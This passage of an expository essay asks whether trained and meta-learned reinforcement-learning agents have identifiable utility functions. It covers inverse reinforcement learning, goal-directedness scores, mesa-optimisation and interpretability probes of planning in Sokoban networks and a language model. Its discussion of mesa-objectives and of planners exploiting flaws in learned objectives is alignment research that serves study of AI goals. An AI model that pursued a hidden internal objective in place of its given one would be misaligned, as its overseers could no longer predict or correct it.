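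Experimenters often have only a fixed set of environments to choose from. For this case, Amin and Singh propose always picking the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward, and they prove that this simple rule does nearly as well as the best possible selection. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds the aim of finding a reward that carries over to new tasks. It notes that most earlier work took its data from one fixed environment, and that even work with several environments tried only to imitate the behaviour in them.

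Meta-learned agents suit this method unusually well. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. A network trained on one maze will probably make mistakes in a second, and those mistakes are weak evidence of what it is pursuing. An agent that adapts in context can learn how the second maze works, and its choices are more informative after that. Its developers already have a large class of environments with the same interface. They can also clear its memory, run the same test a thousand times and change one detail. Because the weights are frozen, earlier tests don't affect later ones, which psychologists can't guarantee with a person or a mouse.

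The method is most informative in environments where the candidate rewards require different behaviour. But if two rewards coincided throughout training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, every environment that could separate them lies outside the training class, where the agent may not be competent. Combining familiar elements, such as the lamp and the penalty, in a new way is a reasonable compromise. The observer also needs to discard the agent's early attempts in each environment, or model what it believed at the time, because exploration looks like a preference for whatever the agent is exploring.

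### Expecting a world or caring about it

Another ambiguity survives every test of this kind. It comes directly from the training objective. With $G_e(h)$ again standing for the return that environment $e$ assigns to history $h$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_h \sum_e P(h \mid \pi, e)\;\underbrace{p(e)\,G_e(h)}_{\text{only the product matters}}.$$

The prior $p(e)$ and the return $G_e$ appear in a policy's score only as a product. If we multiply each environment's prior by any positive number $c_e$ and divide its return by the same number, the product doesn't change. Rescaling the new priors to add up to 1 then changes every policy's score by the same positive factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

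Suppose exactly one of two arms is good, and the agent gets one pull. In one description, the left arm is good with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2, and pulling the good arm is worth 1 whichever it is. In the other, each arm is equally likely to be good, but pulling the good arm is worth 4 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right in the first description, and 2 and 0.5 in the second, a ratio of four to one in both. An agent that pulls left may expect the left arm to be good, or it may care more about the outcome if the left arm is good.

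One might think that evidence would reveal the difference, since evidence changes beliefs and not values. Suppose the agent sees clues before it pulls, and each clue is three times as likely to point right if the right arm is good as if the left arm is:

| Clues pointing right | Unequal priors: value of left, right | Unequal payoffs: value of left, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 2.00, 0.50 | Left |
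| 1 | 0.57, 0.43 | 1.00, 0.75 | Left |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.90 | Right |

In each row, the ratio between left and right is the same under both descriptions. Bayes's rule multiplies each case's weight by the probability of the evidence, whether that weight started out as probability or as value.

Betting doesn't settle the question either. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests measuring an agent's beliefs by comparing uncertain events with lotteries whose odds are known. For example, the agent could choose between a ticket that wins a point if the left arm is good and a ticket that wins a point with probability $k$ on the toss of a weighted coin. With unequal priors, the first ticket is worth 0.8 and the second $k$. With unequal payoffs, a point is worth 4 if the left arm is good and 1 otherwise, so the first ticket is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$ and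 the second $k(\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1) = 2.5k$. The agent is indifferent at $k = 0.8$ either way. The lottery method works only if we assume that a point is worth the same in both cases, which is what we are trying to find out. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Another commenter in the same discussion objects that an agent may not have separate parts for inference and decision.

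Knowing how the developers trained the agent doesn't help either. They might have drawn "left" environments four times as often as "right" ones, or drawn both equally often and multiplied the reward in the left ones by 4. The expected policy-gradient update is 2.5 times as large in the second case, but a proportionally smaller step size cancels the difference. Two networks with the same starting weights would then follow the same path to the same final weights, apart from sampling noise. It would be odd to say that one of them expects the left arm to be good and the other merely cares about it.

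The equivalence requires that the agent's inputs stay the same. If the agent saw a 4 on its display in one kind of environment and a 1 in the other, it could tell from the number which kind it was in. The equivalence can also fail for predictions. An extra output trained to predict which arm is good would settle at 0.8 under the first kind of training and 0.5 under the second, because its loss depends only on how often each case occurs. But the agent's choices needn't depend on that output.

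The confusion matters whenever someone treats an agent's behaviour as a forecast. A doctor who orders a test for a rare and deadly disease probably doesn't think the patient has it. Similarly, if developers train an agent heavily on a rare hazard, its later caution is poor evidence that the hazard is likely.

### Measuring how well a utility function fits

These results concern which utility function an agent has. A separate problem is how much better any utility function describes the agent than an account without one. Two proposals, both inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, quantify this.

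Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two kinds of description in *Agents and Devices* (2018). A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is something that pursues a utility function, apart from occasional random actions. If we start with equal odds, Bayes's rule gives the probability that a system with history $h$ is an agent as

$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{\sum_u w(u)\,P_u(h)}{\sum_u w(u)\,P_u(h) + \sum_d w(d)\,P_d(h)},$$

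where $P_u(h)$ is the probability of the observed actions if the system pursues $u$, $P_d(h)$ is their probability under device $d$, and the weights $w$ favour simple descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on the paths of objects in a small grid world.

A simpler example is a mouse that can smell cheese on its left or right. It has two possible utility functions, liking cheese and disliking it, and four possible devices: always turn left, always turn right, turn towards the smell, and turn away from it. Agent and device are equally likely at the start, as are the descriptions within each kind. A true description predicts each turn correctly 95 per cent of the time. In ten trials, with the cheese five times on each side, the mouse goes to the cheese every time. One of the two utility functions (liking cheese) and one of the four devices (turn towards the smell) fit this equally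 well, and the others hardly fit at all. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore $\tfrac12 / (\tfrac12 + \tfrac14)$, or two thirds. It would still be two thirds after a thousand such trials, because the evidence doesn't distinguish a liking for cheese from a reflex.

A detour would help distinguish the utility function from the reflex. If the cheese is behind a wall, the mouse has to turn away from the smell to reach it. That turn has a probability of 0.95 under the utility function and 0.05 under the reflex, so if the mouse makes it, the odds in favour of the utility function rise from 2:1 to 38:1. A more elaborate device could allow for walls, but it would have less weight because its description would be longer.

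MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach, which gives a score instead of a probability. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence. At each level they use the most random policy that achieves the same expected utility, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Where the agent can see the state, these policies have the form

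$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}.$$

$Q_\beta(s,a)$ is the value of an action, with allowance for the randomness of later choices, and $\beta$ is the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is the advantage of the best of these models over random guessing:

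$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse as their example. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model that matches this behaviour has $\beta = \log 2$. Its average log-probability is

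$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50,$$

compared with $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$ for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One can also read the score as an amount of evidence. Over 20 independent choices, the first mouse's behaviour would typically be about $e^{20 \times 0.193} \approx 47$ times as probable under the cheese model as under random guessing.

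The score doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utility, and is 0 if the agent can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the first mouse a negative score instead.

They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff while wind blows it towards the edge. In one test, they replaced a growing share of an optimal policy's actions with random ones, and the score fell towards 0. In the other, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the environment's own reward fell as the task became easier, because doing well no longer took much precision. They also trained a small neural network to find the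 utility function with the highest score. That score stayed high, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal very well.

Trivial utilities return if the utility may depend on the agent's own actions. Suppose a lamp marks the good arm, which is equally often on the left and on the right, and a network always pulls left. The network scores 0 for the utility "reward", because it does no better than chance, but it scores the maximum of 0.69 per pull for the utility "number of left pulls". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher specify which variables the utility may depend on and leave the actions out. For agents that receive instructions, they recommend including the instruction among the variables, because otherwise an agent that fetches whatever it is told to fetch will appear to have no goal. An agent that pursues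 whatever the current task rewards will also appear to have no goal unless the variables include what the task rewards.

The measure can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome itself. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also appear to have one for tomorrow. The score is also an average over the situations the agent encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be one that keeps predicting behaviour after an experimenter changes the environment, but leave this to later work.

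### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behaviour does not settle which utility function an agent has. They hold that measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) describe how well somebody's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Most of their objections to MEG concern what a researcher has to assume before calculating it. They also criticise attempts to find goals inside a network.

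Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that the agent can't influence. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, all its movements are equally good ways of reaching the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive. They acknowledge that MEG may score such cases 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. A defender can accept that, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence, and a mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese until there is some in the maze.

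It is harder to determine exactly how specific an agent's goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. The run is consistent with all of these goals. Researchers can rule out some of them by swapping the cheese, delaying the meal or feeding the mouse first. But they can always draw more distinctions than they can test, so someone has to decide which ones matter. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was pursuing something that no simple description of its training, such as "reach the yellow line", would have identified.

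Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score can reveal *the* goal of an agent, for much the same reasons as in the results on inverse reinforcement learning, but that doesn't make the scores subjective. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed, and one of them can be wrong. Likewise, once they agree on the environment, the variables and the utility, the mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about the mouse in that maze. If the purpose is prediction, the choice of variables isn't arbitrary either, because only some choices lead to utility functions that still predict the agent's behaviour in new mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

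They also doubt that the methods can cope with more than one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on what the other does. Each may also be reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become intractable. If the agent is frozen, developers can partly avoid this problem by replacing the second mouse with a bot that follows a known script. The bot is then an ordinary part of the environment, and the developers can vary its script. This would show how the agent responds to each fixed opponent, but not what two such agents would do if each were adapting to the other.

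## Is there a utility function inside the network?

Many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, so researchers might hope to find the agent's own by looking inside the network. They can read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a person, but they need to know what would count as a utility function there.

### What would count

Two short programs for the swapping bandit show the difference between representing a utility and not representing one. Both track $b$, the probability that the left arm is the good one.

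```
RULE
update b from the last pull and its reward
if b > 0.5, pull left; otherwise pull right

PLANNER
update b from the last pull and its reward
for each arm:
    p = probability that this arm pays, given b
    score = p × value(reward) + (1 − p) × value(no reward)
pull the arm with the higher score
```

If the planner assigns 1 to a reward and 0 to no reward, the two programs make the same choices after every history, apart from ties. The planner represents those two values as its utility, whereas the rule represents only a belief and maps it directly to an action.

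Reversing a network's behaviour doesn't show that anyone has found a utility, because the network could resemble either the planner or the rule, and both can be reversed. Swapping the planner's two values makes it look for the worse arm, and changing ">" to "<" makes the rule do the same.

A better test is to deduct 0.3 from the reward for each pull of the left arm. If we subtract 0.3 from both of the planner's values for the left arm, it pulls left only when $b$ is above 0.75. If the good arm pays with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the bad one with 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same edit puts the threshold at about 0.69. The planner computes these thresholds itself, but somebody has to calculate each new threshold for the rule and write it in.

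A represented utility therefore has to do more than encode the value of outcomes and help choose actions. It should also be separable from the agent's beliefs, and changing it should redirect the agent sensibly in situations that nobody had in mind when making the change. Some components meet only part of this standard:

| Component | Encodes how good things are | Separable from beliefs | Helps choose actions | One edit carries over |
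|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's two values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An estimate of the return from each action | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The critic in CoinRun | Yes | No | No | No |
| The rule's threshold | No | No | Yes | No |

An estimated return combines beliefs with values. It can be high for the left arm because a reward is likely or because the reward would be worth a lot. Raising the estimate makes the agent pull that arm, but doesn't change what the agent values in other situations.

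Separability also matters for explaining why the agent pulls left. It may expect the left arm to be good, or it may care more about the case where the left arm is good. No behavioural test could distinguish these explanations, but examining the network's internals might, if it had one component for predictions and another for values. Without that division, there might be nothing more to find out.

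### Optimised and optimising

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the idea that training could put an objective inside a network widely known. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. It calls a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimiser* and the network's objective the *mesa-objective*. The planner barely qualifies as an optimiser because it searches over only two options, and the rule does not qualify.

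Their main reason for expecting mesa-optimisers is compression. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and when a task needs a complicated policy, an objective and a search procedure may take up less space than a long list of responses. This depends on the task. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a search is unnecessary. Similarly, in the swapping bandit, one comparison covers every possible history, and that rule is shorter than the planner.

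Vladimir Mikulik, who worked on the 2019 paper, later explained its central idea by distinguishing between what a system is optimised for and what it is optimising for. Engineers may have optimised a bottle cap thoroughly, he noted, but the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Like Turner, he also used evolution as an example. He concluded that an agent's utility, in a loose sense, is not the same as its reward.

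One of his arguments is that the reward can't be the policy's objective because the policy has no access to it. That argument doesn't apply to most meta-learned agents, which receive the reward as an input. In the discussion of Mikulik's essay, one commenter asked what would happen if an agent could see its reward, and compared this to giving people a light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they increased their number of descendants. Such people might make better decisions by evolution's standard, but they might also start to care about the light.

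Still, a network can have access to the reward without representing a utility function that includes it. The rule and the planner both receive the reward and use it as evidence about the arms, but only the planner assigns it a value.

### Does adaptation require search?

The definition of a mesa-optimiser may be too narrow. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selectors, which compare candidates before choosing one, from controllers, such as thermostats, which steer the world directly. A controller needn't represent a utility function explicitly, so an observer has to infer one or measure the controller against several, none of which is the correct one. By 2020, alignment researchers were calling the learned versions "mesa-search" and "mesa-control". The bandit rule is an example of mesa-control.

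Part of that debate was about whether a network that learns in context must be searching. In one forum exchange, a participant argued that if good performance depends on some operation, the network must perform that operation itself, because gradient descent changes the weights only after the network has acted. Another replied that learning implies a lasting change, and that gradient descent could make the same change before the next step. The first offered language modelling as a counterexample, since a model must infer from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. The second accepted this but pointed out that it needn't involve an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

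When the weights are frozen, gradient descent cannot be making the change, so the second participant's original objection no longer applies. But the bandit rule adapts without search. Both participants doubted that the meta-learned agents they knew of predicted the reward for each action and picked the best action.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) makes a stronger case for search. Conjecture, an AI company, argues that most reinforcement learning already meets the conditions for meta-learning, and that scaling up meta-learned agents will probably produce planning, because the policy that training pushes them to approximate has the form

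$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_e P(a_t \mid e, h_t)\, p(e \mid h_t),$$

where $P(a_t \mid e, h_t)$ is the probability of choosing $a_t$ as the best action in environment $e$. A network could approximate the sum by imagining a few likely environments, predicting the consequences of various actions in each, and choosing the action that works best overall.

This is a reason to look for planning, but an equation for the right answer doesn't determine how the network computes it. Conjecture accepts that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once. On the swapping bandit, the sum for the left arm reduces to $b$. The formula also has no term for how good an outcome is. A network could store the best action for each environment and weight those actions by its beliefs, as Thompson sampling does on average, without representing a utility.

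### Must a sufficiently general agent have a utility?

Thane Ruthenis thinks that advanced meta-learning can't be separated from maximising a utility. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which he labels highly speculative, he asks what a system would need to enter any unfamiliar environment, learn how it works and perform well. A fixed collection of rules is enough for a limited set of environments, but a universal system can't store the right rules for every environment, so it has to produce new ones. To do that, it needs a way to judge which rules are better. Ruthenis identifies this standard with the system's utility function.

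Ruthenis uses a platform game to show where fixed rules fail. If only the height of a jump varies between levels, the agent can measure it and adjust its movements by a stored formula. He calls this "trivial meta-learning". If jumping also fires a projectile in some levels, the agent should avoid jumping near fragile vases there, and should jump to attack an enemy only if there are no spikes overhead. With enough such combinations, the agent can't store a separate adjustment for each. It has to work out which changes would be improvements, and Ruthenis argues that this requires a goal.

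The swapping bandit is a clear case of trivial meta-learning, because the agent only has to adjust one number. AdA is a more serious candidate, since it had to handle new combinations of objects and rules, but its developers gave it the goal as an input. An agent that receives its reward as an input could also use that reward as its standard of success, trying actions and repeating those that lead to reward. It could then tell better outcomes from worse ones, but not necessarily before experiencing them.

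Even if Ruthenis is right that a universal agent needs an internal standard, the agent may not use the same one everywhere. It might judge success one way when navigating and another way when handling objects, with no common scale. Ruthenis expects such divisions to disappear as planning comes to dominate the network's other habits, because planning copes better with new situations. Training would favour this shift only to the extent that it included new situations. Training has no further effect once the weights are frozen, but planning could still gain influence through what the agent keeps in memory.

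Beren Millidge similarly concludes that advanced agents will have to learn their utility function from examples, because writing one down is difficult. Suppose developers want an agent to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. If the function scores what the agent currently sees, the agent will stare at paperclips instead of making more, because the ones it can't see don't count. If the function scores the agent's internal picture of the world, the developers have to understand that picture in advance, including any changes the agent later makes to it.

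His argument is strongest for agents that plan. The environment may supply a reward after each real action, but it doesn't supply one for an imagined future, so the agent needs some way of scoring it. However, this doesn't show that training will produce a planner. An agent that only has to act well in its current situation could have learned good responses without planning, as in the bandit rule.

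A learned utility function may also predict a planner's actions poorly. The planner searches for the future with the highest score, but a learned scoring function makes mistakes. Millidge notes that planners therefore tend to find strange futures that the function overrates rather than good ones. A researcher who examined the function only on ordinary outcomes could correctly conclude that it favoured paperclips and still fail to predict what the agent does.

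### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 DeepMind researchers found that a recurrent network trained on the game by a model-free method seemed to plan, although it had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. The network does several rounds of computation before each move.

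The game's rules are fixed and the whole board is visible, so this network has less to find out than the agent on the circle. But it also has a memory and solves new levels with frozen weights. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who works on these networks, told the podcast AXRP that they solved about 5 per cent more levels if they could process the starting position for longer. The networks had also learned to gain processing time by pacing around without touching the boxes, mostly at the start of a level. When the researchers gave a network extra processing time, it no longer did the pacing it would otherwise have done over the next few moves.

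Behaviour like this could come from clever habits rather than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside such a network, which had three layers and was trained on 250 million moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another set predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

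The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting.

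To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. Without any edits, the network took the short path. The researchers then added the patterns found by the probes to the network's activations, marking the short path as unused and the long path as the one to take. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

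| Successful edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network contains a plan that affects what it does, but it isn't evidence that the network represents a utility function. After every successful edit, the network still put all the boxes on the targets, so the edit had changed only how it reached that outcome. An edit to a utility function might have made the network leave one box off its target or avoid the targets altogether.

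*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives a clue that something in the network prefers good plans to bad ones. When the researchers forced the network to adopt a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The study also gives a reason not to rely on probes alone. Most of the probes predicted well, but only the box-direction probe strongly affected behaviour when the researchers used it to edit the network.

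A network can prefer shorter routes without scoring them. A search that extends every route one square at a time will complete the shortest route first without comparing lengths. Garriga-Alonso describes a simpler case, a different network that solved mazes by filling in dead ends until only the path to the goal remained. One can call that planning, but no step assigns a value to an outcome.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the Sokoban mechanism in more detail. Certain parts of the network's memory, called path channels, store future pushes. For example, high activation at a location in a channel means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. When a route fails, a negative value spreads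 backwards along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can form.

This negative value comes closest to an evaluation of all the Sokoban results, because it encodes something bad about a plan and affects which plan the network keeps. But it seems to record that a route doesn't work, which is a belief about the game. To find a utility, researchers would need to find what makes the network treat a box on a target as better than a box elsewhere, and show that changing it gives the network a different aim.

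Garriga-Alonso originally expected to find something more like the planner for the bandit. He thought researchers might find a set of scores for possible futures, followed by a step that picked the highest, even if they couldn't understand how the network predicted those futures. He is now less confident that dangerous long-term behaviour would need such a mechanism, because a short chain of reasoning could be enough. He also suspects that networks handle short-term goals through stored skills instead of explicit evaluation.

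His interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared the Sokoban edits with Turner's work on steering a maze-solving network by changing its activations. As Filan understands Turner, such a network contains several competing drives, including one towards cheese, and the strongest at any moment determines what it does. Garriga-Alonso thinks this is broadly right for trained networks, though he expects Sokoban to select more strongly for a single goal. Weakening the drive towards cheese would be closer to changing a goal than editing a route is. But a drive that is simply on or off doesn't rank outcomes, and several drives need not add up to a consistent ranking.

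### Maps and plans in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

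On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as going right. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs with no door. In those runs, three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

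The attraction to a useless key might look like a utility for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may come from the model's training text, where keys in games usually help the player. This text could have given the model a false belief that the key will be useful, a separate liking for keys, or a habit of moving towards them, and the model's behaviour in these grids doesn't show which.

They then tried to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On grids where this probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent. The representation was harder to recover after the model had reasoned about its move in writing.

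The reconstructed maps help show whether a bad move was reasonable given the model's internal picture of the grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement is probably chance, though, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid.

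Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time after the model's written reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent before it. Accuracy was much lower for longer sequences, at best 7.3 per cent for five moves in a row, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The model's activations therefore contain some information about a plan, mostly about its first few steps.

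The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for Sokoban. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Its choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

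Even a successful edit of the goal's position would have changed a belief, because the probe labelled "goal" finds where the model represents the goal square as being, not what makes the model go there. The researchers had told the model to go there in the prompt. The study therefore provides evidence of a map, a rough plan and behaviour that mostly serves the given goal, but it doesn't identify a value.

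### A theorem about world models

We can draw conclusions about an agent's beliefs without inspecting its network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other.

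The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, suppose each pull of an arm gives a reward with probability 0.8. The agent must commit to getting either more than $k$ rewards in 100 pulls or at most $k$. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" up to $k = 79$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 80$. An observer can work out the probability to within about 0.01 just from where the agent switches.

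Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to $n$ successive steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability $P$ of moving from one state to another, with

$$|\hat P - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.8, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.9 does far worse, but the bound is the same if it maintains that level on goals with 901 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

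The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to random policies and to environments the agent sees only in part, which brings it closer to meta-learned agents.

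The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that an observer can extract one from its policy. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. Researchers could similarly recover the counts of heads and tails from a recurrent network's memory, but extracting the world model requires only the agent's choices.

This theorem can't be turned directly into one about utilities, because it takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues describe it as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The closest equivalent for utilities is therefore inverse reinforcement learning, which yields an ascribed utility and leaves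 the ambiguities described earlier.

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions of rationality, the agent acts as if it were maximising some utility function given some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that such a utility function and beliefs may exist even for a random policy, which needn't have learned anything.

There is also reason to expect competence to constrain an agent's beliefs more than its utilities. Agents that are good at achieving many goals in the same environment all face the same probabilities, so their policies must reflect those probabilities. They don't need to share a utility function, since an agent that gathers boxes can be as competent as one that scatters them. A theorem might show that agents of a certain kind must have some standard for evaluating outcomes, but competence alone couldn't determine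 which standard.

Even a meta-learned agent's knowledge of the reward may be a belief rather than part of a utility function. Suppose an agent has found the reward in the north of one circle, and researchers copy its memory into an identical agent on another circle. If the second agent goes north, the researchers have changed where it expects reward. To find a represented utility, they would need an edit that changed what the agent does with that expectation. For example, an edit that halved the value of northern rewards should make the agent choose a reward in the south over a slightly larger one in the north, even on circles the researchers had never tested.

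## Are learned utility functions real or useful fictions?

If researchers could use one edit to halve the value an agent assigns to northern rewards, and the agent then acted accordingly on every circle, most people would agree that the researchers had found part of a utility function. An agent that behaves just as well but has no such part is harder to interpret.

The planner and the rule for the swapping bandit are useful for comparing the answers. Both track $b$, the probability that the left arm is the good one, but only the planner scores the arms, while the rule pulls left whenever $b$ is above 0.5. Suppose the left arm now pays in blue tokens and the right arm in red ones, and a board shows what a token of each colour is worth. The board showed 1 for both colours throughout training. The planner multiplies each arm's chance of paying by the number for its colour, whereas the rule does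 not use the board. Both agents are frozen, and they still make the same choices within the training class.

### Utilities that an agent encodes

Representational realists hold that a utility function is real only if the agent encodes it and it causes the agent's choices. On this view, the planner has a utility function and the rule does not. The best argument for the view is that it makes the utility function part of a causal explanation. The planner pulled left because the left arm had the higher score, and a low enough value for blue tokens would have reversed the choice. Nothing in the rule represents the value of a token, so mentioning that value doesn't help explain how the rule works. Someone who has read the planner's code can also predict how it will respond to a change on the board before the board has changed.

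The main difficulty is deciding what counts as encoding a utility function. Suppose a planner stores the numbers 0, 1 and 4 for three outcomes, but takes their square roots before averaging them. It can have the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. The certain outcome is worth 1 either way. The gamble averages 1.6 using the stored numbers but only 0.8 using their square roots, so the planner takes the certain outcome. The utilities 0, 1 and 2 predict its choices, but the planner doesn't store that list anywhere.

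A realist can answer that the agent encodes these utilities in the stored numbers and the square-root step together. But if storage and processing can encode a utility together, it is harder to deny that the threshold rule encodes one too, since its threshold of 0.5 is exactly right for tokens of equal value. The realist can reply that changing a stored number redirects the planner sensibly in many situations, while the rule needs a new threshold for each situation. That is a difference of degree, and nobody has said how many situations are enough for an agent to count as encoding a utility.

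### Dennett's patterns

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compares three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the machine's electrical states. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that the parts work. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, and works out the most rational move. The best chess programs of the time were too complicated to predict from the physical or design stance, so an opponent did better with the intentional stance.

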